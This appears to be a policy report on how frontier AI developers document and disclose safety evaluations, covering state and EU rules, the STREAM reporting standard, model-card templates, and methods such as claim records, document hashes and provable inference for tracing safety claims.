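Two people in the audit business have asked for rules. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible audit market would protect both the public and careful auditors, who now compete with auditors who do less. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable because, without minimum standards, a company can choose the auditor that asks for the least access.

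A June 2026 executive order created another private channel, a voluntary framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release, according to an AP story in Newsday (2026). In September, a coalition letter to Trump from ARI (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, so at that point outsiders couldn't read even the rules of the review.

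### Whether Washington will override the states

No federal law had overridden the California or New York rules by early December 2026. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order doesn't repeal those laws by itself.

Congress could override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differing state laws to remain in place for now after November's midterm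 elections, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress replaced it with a law that required only confidential filings, developers could stop publishing transparency reports, and readers would again have only what companies chose to release.

### More documents, mostly out of sight

The laws make the public record slightly less scattered. Because a system card can serve as the transparency report in both states, large developers have a legal reason to include at least a summary of their risk assessment in it. One safety framework might also meet the requirements of several regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines material from the EU code with common elements of companies' existing policies, although METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the code.

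Overall, these legal duties increase the number of documents a developer must produce. A large developer that releases a model in early 2027 may need a system card and a framework for the public, summaries of internal risks for two state offices (which could receive identical text), a model report for EU regulators and an auditor's report for its board. If it is selling shares, its securities filings may contain another version of the same safety claim. Neither state requires the public card to mention the private filings. Listing the date and version of each related filing in the card would at least tell readers that the evidence exists, without revealing secrets.

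Of these documents, the EU model report comes closest to a complete record of one model's safety case. It would be the most useful to outside readers, but they will usually see at most a summary.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | What the public can see | What a regulator can see | What an outside auditor or evaluator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Framework; transparency report with reasons for redactions; anonymised annual incident reports from 2027 | The public documents, summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Whatever the developer agrees to show; no right of access |
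| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary | The model report, nearly always unredacted; further documents and access to the model on demand | Whatever the developer agrees to show; experts appointed by the Commission can get access to the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a list of large developers; annual incident reports from 2028 | As in California, plus ownership details and faster incident reports | Whatever the developer agrees to show; no right of access |
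| White House Accord, voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December | A roadmap for safety controls | No filing specified | The company's controls, on terms that the company and auditor agree; findings go to a board committee |

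## Reporting standards for safety evaluations

California and New York require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but neither state sets a minimum level of detail. Several groups of researchers have proposed reporting standards that would set one. The most thorough one for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

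The first version of STREAM applies only to benchmarks. It also grades only the reporting, so a report on a poor test can earn full marks if it gives readers enough information to see that the test is poor. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
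|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would indicate danger or rule it out; a sample question and answer | To judge whether the test has much to do with a real attack |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for an AI grader, which model, its instructions and any check on its accuracy | An easy format or a careless grader can change the score |
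| Elicitation (3) | Model versions; active safeguards and attempts to get around them; prompts, tools and computing limits | A low score may come from a filter or a half-hearted test |
| Performance (3) | Suitable summary scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | To separate real differences from chance and spot selective reporting |
| Baseline (5) | For a human comparison, who took part, how they scored and what time and tools they had; otherwise, the reason for having none and another point of comparison | To know whether 60% is a novice's score or an expert's |
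| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have changed it; expected improvements; time to consider the results before release; disagreements | To follow the step from scores to a safety claim |

Some of the less obvious items prevent particular mistakes. An average can hide a rare but dangerous answer, so McCaslin and colleagues expect both a model's best score and its mean to be informative. Human experts who have too little time or no reason to try hard may score badly, making the model look more dangerous than it is. If the safety team had the results for only a day before release, readers have reason to doubt that anyone considered them carefully.

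Under STREAM, the developer should also report a sample question, the source of the answer key, a human comparison and a measure of uncertainty alongside the hypothetical Heron's score of 41 out of 100. If the 100 questions are a random sample of possible questions, the 95% interval is about 31 to 51 (41 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100)), which is well below the developer's threshold of 60. If Heron had scored 55, the result would have been much less reassuring, because the interval would have been about 45 to 65, which includes the threshold.

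### How graders score a report

Each criterion has a minimum and further details required for full credit. A report gets half a point for meeting the whole minimum, and one point if it also includes all or most of the further details. If any part of the minimum is missing, it normally gets nothing. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. If Heron's developer reported running the test ten times but gave no such measure, the report would score zero on that criterion.

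Graders apply the first five groups of criteria to each test separately and the last group once to the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, although some criteria are alternatives that can't both apply to the same test.

The information also has to be in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human expert scores but the developer's report leaves them out, the developer gets no credit. This rule addresses the problem of scattered evidence, because readers don't have to know that another document exists.

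### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It grades individual tests and gives no company an overall score. The totals below differ because not every criterion applies to every test.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
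|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended answers | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and a weapons-knowledge benchmark (its highest count) | 5 of 19 |

The study counts a maximum of 23 criteria, apparently because it merges alternatives such as human and automated grading. For 16 of these criteria, at least one report partly satisfied the requirement, and for eight, at least one report fully satisfied it. Developers could therefore improve their reports a lot just by adopting one another's practices.

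None of the three reports even partly met any of the other seven standards. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: a sample question, a full description of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. On the last, Anthropic didn't explain how its thresholds for individual tests would combine into a higher risk rating, and OpenAI used internal "indicative thresholds".

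The lack of sample questions is hard to excuse as an oversight. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* recommended that reports on biological benchmarks include one sample question, with any hazardous parts removed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had founded the forum with Microsoft, all published their reports within the next four months, and none included a question. For Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether these tested factual recall or the ability to plan.

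Reed and colleagues also show how much leaving out human scores can matter. Stein-Perlman had already criticised Google for giving none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test than the model did.

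OpenAI's results on the same virology test depended on the question format. When each question had one correct choice, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which helped design the test, later required models to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but it could hardly have explained the difference because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

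These results have limitations. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and still found that grading required judgement. They settled disagreements in meetings and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the grades. They also chose some of the most detailed reports available. By contrast, Meta's account of its own tests in this area had minimal detail and no quantitative results, according to a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute. The three reports also predate STREAM, so their low scores don't show that developers rejected it.

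### Trying the criteria on 2026 cards

The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrates STREAM's criteria on interpretation. In the summary of the *Claude Fable 5* card, Anthropic concludes that the model has reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons, but not the higher one, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and under STREAM, developers should disclose that kind of doubt. For full credit, Anthropic would also have to summarise the reasons for the doubt and explain how it dealt with them.

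Anthropic adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic doesn't specify in the summary what further result would have put the model over the higher threshold, so a grader would have to look for this in the card's detailed section.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have different biology safeguards, so Anthropic would have to state clearly in its September card for both models which safeguards were active in each test.

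METR's summary in the Opus 5.5 card covers AI research, not biology, but McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to AI research. Under an extended STREAM, the card would get credit for METR's account of what it tested, how many tasks it used, and how far readers should rely on the results.

Anthropic would not lose marks under STREAM for leaving METR's caveats out of the executive summary, because STREAM has no criterion for whether a summary matches the details it summarizes.

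### A test, a model or a release

*Eval Factsheets*, by Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2025), proposes documenting each test separately from the models it is used on. Its 27 questions cover who made the test, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. Many system cards could then refer to the same factsheet.

The example factsheets cover tests of image recognition, programming and conversation, but none covers a test of dangerous capabilities. The one for MT-Bench, a conversation test, still shows how a factsheet could prevent a bad safety claim. It lists safety assessment among the test's unsuitable uses because the test doesn't check for harmful outputs.

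*EvalCards* has one card per model, and the researchers filled in three, marking whatever they couldn't find as unavailable. For OLMo 2, an open model, the developer had averaged the safety results from six datasets into one number, so readers couldn't see how the model did on any particular risk. The researchers found no specific safety evaluations for Qwen3-4B-Base. Google's launch post for Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings. Each card also has a row for outside assessments, with the evaluator's name and a link to its report, which would help readers trace a claim.

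The third proposal covers a single release or checkpoint of an open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

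The paper also reports that 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields, but this figure is probably too high. Its keyword search counted any word beginning with "capabilit" towards chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so a mention of a model's coding capabilities could apparently have contributed to the total.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that focuses on a model's "heritage", meaning the other models it was built from, learned from or took feedback from. This matters because a model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's blind spots. The card also records how the developer trained the model to behave safely and how the model responds to attempted misuse. Benchmark scores are optional.

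Under the template, safety findings apply only to one specific release. Anyone who significantly modifies the model must rerun the safety evaluation rather than copy the old card. That is stricter than describing safeguards as "largely the same" as before, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2, though Chae and colleagues did not design the template for closed models like GPT-5.2.

| Proposal | Unit | Main content |
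|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Each test of a model, within one report | Method, result and interpretation |
| *Eval Factsheets* | A test | Purpose, design and reliability, whichever model takes it |
| *EvalCards* | A model | Benchmark results, safety results and outside assessments |
| Open-weight safety card | A release or checkpoint | Heritage, safety training, observed behaviour and known gaps |

### Who uses these standards

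There is little evidence that developers have adopted any of the four. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues wrote that recent efforts of this kind "remain proposals on paper". Their own Evaluation Cards avoid part of the problem because software compiles them from existing sources. *EvalCards* concedes that it has not yet shown its format to be useful.

Evaluators have gone further, but with a different standard. SecureBio follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 in every assessment, mainly to keep its work independent and transparent. Two of STREAM's authors work at SecureBio and two at METR, so evaluators at least know about STREAM.

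Governments have published looser guidance. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and method, the model's configuration and the uncertainty in the results. The UK's AI Security Institute makes similar recommendations, including that reports describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The last recommendation might help with the executive summary problem.

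### Objections and replies

Safety teams often have little time before a release, and the forms are long. By the study's count, a report on six benchmarks could need 113 grades, with 18 for each benchmark and five for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a rigorous team already has most of this information, that many answers take only a few sentences, and that their three-page template might save time.

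Reporting the number of questions or runs seems inexpensive, but comparing a model's results with human performance costs more. In one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. A developer can avoid this expense by using published human scores or explaining why it made no comparison.

Chae and colleagues consider the more general objection that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices cost a lot and rarely help consumers. They reply that people who build on open-weight models are more knowledgeable than ordinary consumers. But their template is several pages long, and a hobbyist who has modified a downloaded model may not know many of the answers.

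The number of templates is also a problem, and some have similar names. *EvalCards* and Evaluation Cards are different projects, and the examples in *Eval Factsheets* are headed "Evaluation card". Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) proposed another form in *ReproEvalCard* after finding no controls for randomness in 75% of the 55 papers they audited. Bordes and colleagues argue that forms documenting different things can work together, with a system card referring to a separate factsheet for each test.

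Linking to a factsheet conflicts with STREAM's rule that everything must be in one document. It avoids repetition, but readers may not follow the link, and the factsheet may change. For a safety claim, it would be better to repeat the few facts that affect the conclusion and link to a fixed version of the rest.

Developers might also write reports mainly to score well. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone checked the answer key independently. But a developer that never compared its AI grader with human graders can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. This makes sense for a standard that measures openness, but it means a report can score high even if the testing was weak. McCaslin and colleagues also admit that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has ignored a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances.

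Chae and colleagues suggest that selective disclosure would be harder if a model's safety card, use policy and licence had to agree. This is a weak safeguard on its own, since the same developer usually chooses all three. Their other suggestion, checks by outside auditors and the platforms that host models, is more promising.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for tests involving biological weapons. STREAM lets a developer withhold hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. The public then has to trust the independent body, but knows that someone outside the company has seen the material. Developers may also worry that a published question will end up in training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues reply that releasing one question is much less risky than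 releasing the whole set.

### What a complete report leaves unsolved

STREAM's first version gives only preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI and provide some of the most informative evidence. Developers increasingly rely on these studies as models approach the top score on many benchmarks. But a safe study may have to use a harmless substitute for a dangerous substance, and a few days of testing may not show what a novice could learn in months.

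Even when a report is complete, the claim that relies on it may be in a different document. In the July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic supports its conclusion on alignment risk partly by citing its assessment of Fable 5. If STREAM covered alignment, its single-document rule would give the Opus 5 card no credit for evidence that appears only in the older Fable 5 card. Graders would see that evidence was missing, but readers still wouldn't know which version of the Fable 5 card to open or whether Anthropic had since revised its view.

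STREAM also grades only the report, although a safety claim may later appear in a launch post, an investor filing or a letter to Congress. A developer could describe a test perfectly in its system card and misdescribe it in any of these without changing its score.

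## How to cite a safety claim so that it can be traced

A reader can catch a misdescribed test in an investor filing only by tracing the claim back to the test. People who cite datasets, software and medical trials have faced a similar problem, and most of their solutions would work for safety claims with little change.

### Links that break and pages that change

Most references to safety evidence are ordinary web links. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later. Pages that survive may no longer contain what the writer saw. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), by Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, checked web pages cited in scientific articles and found that the content had changed in more than three out of four cases.

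AI companies probably maintain their safety pages better than the average website owner does, so changed content is a bigger worry than dead links. On 22 September 2026, for example, OpenAI revised the scores in GPT-6 Astra's card for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Links made to the card two weeks earlier now led to different numbers. The same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and had put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The card therefore contains results from two versions of the same tests, and a citation of "the Astra card" doesn't show which version is meant.

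### Methods from other fields

In 2014, FORCE11, a group of researchers, librarians and publishers, issued principles for citing data. Under these principles, a citation should identify the specific version that supports a claim, and the identifier and description should outlast the data. Permanent descriptions would be especially useful for safety evidence because so much of it is private. A developer can withhold a test's questions and still publish a lasting description of them.

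A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that still leads to a document after its owner moves it. Zenodo, a free research archive at CERN, gives each version of a deposit its own DOI and gives the deposit as a whole another that always leads to the latest version. If Anthropic had deposited its Opus 4.6 card there, the copies with changelogs ending on 10 and 17 February would have different DOIs, and someone with the earlier copy could find the later one.

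DOIs identify documents, but a claim also depends on what people did to produce it. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard (2013) describes this in terms of entities, activities and agents. For the hypothetical Heron:

- The 3 March snapshot, the 100 questions and the score of 41 are entities.
- The test run is an activity, which used the snapshot and the questions and generated the score.
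- The developer's biology team is the agent responsible for the run.

The sentence "Heron is safe for biology" in the launch post is another entity, derived from the score, and its agent may be the marketing team. If these links were machine-readable, software could trace the launch post back to the questions. If the developer later found a mistake in the questions, the software could also list every score and sentence that relied on them.

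A nanopublication is a single claim published in machine-readable form, with separate records of where the claim came from and who published it. This separation is useful for outside tests. For example, METR produced the findings in its summary for the Opus 5.5 card, but Anthropic published the card. The format suits a statement like "41 of 100" better than one like "the risk is low", which may rest on sixty pages of argument.

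Medical trials also get an identifier before they have results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. The registry entry lists what the researchers plan to measure, and its number appears in later papers about the trial. The COMPare project at Oxford used registry entries and trial protocols to check 67 trials in five leading journals. It found 354 planned outcomes missing from the papers and 357 new ones that were not disclosed as additions. Registration hadn't stopped researchers from switching outcomes, but it let outsiders count the switches. Registering safety tests would also partly meet Stein-Perlman's request that companies state in advance what would change their minds.

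Security researchers assign CVE numbers to software flaws. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose complementing these with a similar number for each known hazard in an AI system. If each incident had an identifier too, a reader could have seen at once that Anthropic's fourth break-in was an addition to the first three and that the UK institute's case was separate.

### A minimal claim record

Twelve fields would be enough to trace most claims. Six are the parts of a complete safety claim: the conclusion in its exact wording, the model snapshot, the safeguards, the test version, the result with its sample size, and the threshold. The other six are the document (with version and page), who ran the test, the date, the location of the evidence, the redaction status, and any earlier claim it replaces. For a benchmark score, the test version should include the split and the metric.

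*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) is the nearest existing template. Samadi rates a document from 0 to 4 in eight categories and weights the ratings to get a total out of 100, with the most weight (18) on safeguards and remaining risk. He gives partial credit for redactions that the developer explains. He labels confidence in the evidence separately from the total, because a well-organised document may rely on evidence that outsiders can't see. Because his template is for judging a claim and a claim record only helps people find the evidence, the record needs some fields that he doesn't list separately, such as the sample size and the claim's predecessor.

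Samadi also had to correct the research dossier he started from, which dated OpenAI's framework five months too late and relied on version 2.0 of Google's framework when version 3.1 was current. He lists Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report as "updated on 26 May 2026", so a title that includes a month can still refer to more than one version.

The miscounted employee survey in that report makes a good test of the record, because the history of the claim is unusually well documented.

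| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The sentence beginning "None of the participants believed" |
| Document, version and page | Anthropic's Risk Report, February 2026, original text, section on automated research |
| Model snapshot | Claude Opus 4.6; employees answered from experience, so there may be no single snapshot |
| Safeguards | Not relevant to the question |
| Test version | Employee survey, with follow-up questions to five people |
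| Who ran it | Anthropic (first-party) |
| Date | By 10 February 2026, when Anthropic first published the result |
| Result and sample size | Published as 0 of 16; in fact 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly |
| Threshold | Replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest software improvements |
| Location of evidence | Counts in METR's review; **no public page has the follow-up exchanges** |
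| Redaction status | No marked redactions in the section, but Anthropic only summarised some of its evidence |
| What it replaces | "0 of 16" in the Sabotage Risk Report; METR has since suggested a correction |

An Anthropic employee who filled this in that February would presumably have written "0 of 16", and the record would have looked complete. Records don't prevent errors like this one, but if the result field had required the answers from before and after the follow-up, the employee would have had to account for all sixteen people and might have noticed that one was missing.

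Most writers don't have room for a table, but they can put the same record in a sentence: "In the original text of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 met its threshold, but METR found that one had not answered the question."

### A score from OpenAI's hallucinations page

The document and model fields need more care for scores from OpenAI's October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The update has a separate web page for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and OpenAI also offers the full update as a PDF. A record for a score on that web page should give the web page's title, the publication date (7 October 2026) and the PDF page number.

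"GPT-6 Luna" is too vague for the snapshot field, because OpenAI has documented Luna in three places since September. A writer who cites a hallucination rate from the October page should check the later addendum on OpenAI's hub for a newer rate. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI's September launch post, has a section on factuality, so someone who searches for Luna's accuracy may well find results for the earlier release.

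The citation should also include a source for the test settings. For its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way, and ran its capability tests at the highest. A hallucination test could reasonably count as either a safety test or a capability test, so the writer should take its setting from the October document and not assume that the August rule still applied. The writer should also check where a comparison table's figures for older models come from. OpenAI took those in its GPT-5.6 card from recent snapshots, so they may differ from the figures it published when the older models came out.

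No public page can establish that the OpenAI model behind a published score is the model customers now get. OpenAI can name a snapshot, but readers have to take the company's word that it tested that snapshot and still serves it.

### Fixing a redacted document in time

A developer that can't publish a document can still publish its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the file is one line or 300 pages. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

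A developer could publish a hash of its unredacted risk report on the day it publishes the redacted version. California already requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years. If a regulator or court later obtained that text, it could compute the hash and compare it with the published one to check that nobody had edited the text since publication.

The developer should hash a fixed file such as a PDF, because web pages change for trivial reasons. In September, ConductAtlas logged a revision of the web page for OpenAI's GPT-5 card that only removed a heading and replaced three links to related articles. Those edits would have changed the page's hash.

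With a single hash, the developer has to reveal the whole document before anyone can check any of it. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) solves this. Suppose a report has eight redacted passages. The developer hashes each passage, combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and publishes only that top hash.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example combines two numbers *a* and *b* by taking the remainder when 3*a* + 5*b* is divided by 97. The first row gives made-up hashes for the eight passages.

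| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Passages 1 to 8 | 12, 47, 83, 5, 60, 31, 78, 22 |
| Pairs | 77, 80, 44, 53 |
| Groups of four | 49, 9 |
| Top hash, published | 95 |

A year later, the developer reveals passage 5. It also gives the reader three hashes: 31 (passage 6), 53 (passages 7 and 8 together) and 49 (passages 1 to 4 together). The reader hashes the revealed passage, gets 60, and works upwards:

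1. 3 × 60 + 5 × 31 = 335, which leaves 44.
2. 3 × 44 + 5 × 53 = 397, which leaves 9.
3. 3 × 49 + 5 × 9 = 192, which leaves 95.

The result matches the published hash. If the developer had rewritten the passage so that its hash became 61, the same steps would have given 47, 18 and finally 43. The other seven passages stay secret. The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the number of passages, so revealing one passage from a report of 1,024 would take only ten.

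The toy rule has only 97 possible results, so it would be easy to cheat. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶, but a short redacted passage can still be guessed. If the passage was just a figure between 1.00 and 3.00, an outsider could hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random string to each passage before hashing it, and reveals the string along with the passage.

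A match proves that the committed document contained the passage, in that position and with that wording, by the day the hash appeared. This only works if the developer can't backdate the hash, so the developer should also give a copy of the hash to an evaluator or a public archive.

A match doesn't show that the passage is true. Passage 6 might contradict passage 5, and the developer might never reveal it. The developer could also have hashed a document that its managers never used, or published hashes of several drafts and later revealed the most flattering one. The tree also can't include evidence that nobody wrote down.

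In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". If Anthropic had also published a hash of the private version, the hash would not have revealed the doubts in it. When METR described those doubts in November, Anthropic could have released that one passage, and readers could have checked it against the hash without relying on METR's account.

### Tying a result to a model

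A hash can show that the text of a claim hasn't changed, but readers still have to trust that the named model produced the result. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to prove it. The provider first commits to a model, which works much like publishing a hash of its weights. It then issues each response with a proof that the committed model produced it. Checking the proof, a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), doesn't require seeing the weights.

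Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The usual worry is that a service might quietly pass requests to a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators have a related problem, because they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one people are using.

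The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Committing to the model is a one-time step that takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5 MB file for users to download. One H100 (a common data-centre chip) can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in roughly 20 seconds.

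At those speeds, proving a short safety test is practical. If Heron were a similar model and each of the 100 test questions took 1,024 tokens, one chip could produce the proofs in about 16 minutes. The proofs would take up 1.9 GB, and an evaluator could check them in about half an hour. Anyone who later received a reply from Heron with a proof could check that proof against the same commitment, which would link the test to the product.

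This is a big improvement on the earlier VerInf system, which took about 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. VerInf's proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. However, VerInf ran on a small desktop machine and proved a somewhat different task, so not all of the improvement is due to better methods.

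The main obstacle is still GPU time. Pogorelec reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. A provider could instead prove only a random sample of its replies. At the lower figure, proving one reply in 100 would add 72% to the provider's GPU time, and proving one in 1,000 would add about 7%. The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, or it could use the right model only for those.

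FlashProve's design also has to match its code. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and a slow reference version of the checker. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Even a perfect proof covers only the model. A reader couldn't tell from a proof tied to the weights alone whether Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had produced an answer, because the two differ only in their safeguards. The provider would have to prove separately that its filters had run. A proof also wouldn't show that the questions were good or that the developer had reported every run.

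A weaker alternative, hardware attestation, is already on sale. The chip signs a statement about the software running on it. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, describes this as the option available now for showing an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker, and the H100's guarantee doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. That may be good enough for an evaluator who mainly worries about a careless mix-up between snapshots, but probably not for one who suspects the developer of cheating, since the developer may well control the machines.

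### Rules for developers, evaluators and writers

Developers have the most to do, because they control the documents that everyone else cites.

- Give every public document a version number, and keep old versions at fixed addresses with a notice that leads to the newest one.
- Put the snapshot, safeguards and reasoning setting next to each table of results.
- Rename a test when its questions or grader change.
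- Publish a claim record for each conclusion in the executive summary, including any taken from an older document.
- Correct an error in the document that contains it, even if a newer document already has the right figure.
- Publish a hash of the unredacted text on the day the redacted version comes out.

Evaluators should use the developer's own name for the snapshot they tested, give the test dates, and note any other name it has, as METR did for Mythos 5.2. An evaluator that reviews a document should identify the exact version, ideally by its hash. It should also register its main question before testing begins. If the developer has published a hash of an unredacted report, the evaluator can use it to confirm that it read that text. This takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets.

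For journalists, researchers and anyone else who repeats a safety claim:

- Cite the document that contains the result, not the launch post or news story that led to it.
- Save a copy in a public archive and cite its date.
- Keep any condition that would change a reader's mind in the same sentence as the number. "With its safeguards off" takes four words.
- Look for a newer version, a changelog or an outside review just before publishing.
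- Write "I could not find the sample size" and not "the company did not report it", unless you have checked every document where it could be.

### What it would cost, and who might do it

Most of this takes little time or money. Depositing a PDF in Zenodo is free, and hashing one takes less than a second. If a record takes half an hour to fill in and a system card has 20 main conclusions, the records would take ten hours of staff time. That is little compared with the work of writing a 300-page document, but it would come just before a release, when the safety team is busiest. Records for every benchmark score would take far more time and help far fewer readers.

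Developers' lawyers may be a bigger obstacle. Cautious ones might prefer a vague sentence to twelve exact fields, because a precise record makes it easier to show that a statement was wrong. That matters more now that California can penalise misleading statements. However, a dated record of the evidence behind a statement would also help a company use the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

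Version numbers and changelogs seem most likely to spread. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish changelogs for some cards, and companies that sign the EU's code have to prepare one for regulators. Evaluators may well adopt claim records before developers do, since several already disclose their access and terms similarly, and a good record protects them when a developer summarises their work too generously. Developers would probably adopt claim records only if large customers or regulators, such as New York's new office, asked for them.

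Hashes of redacted reports would be easy to introduce, but a developer gains little from them until someone accuses it of changing a document. Routine proofs of inference will take longer to introduce, because they multiply the computation required and need the provider's cooperation. It would be best to start with the few tests on which a release decision depends, where even 94 times the computation for a hundred answers is trivial.
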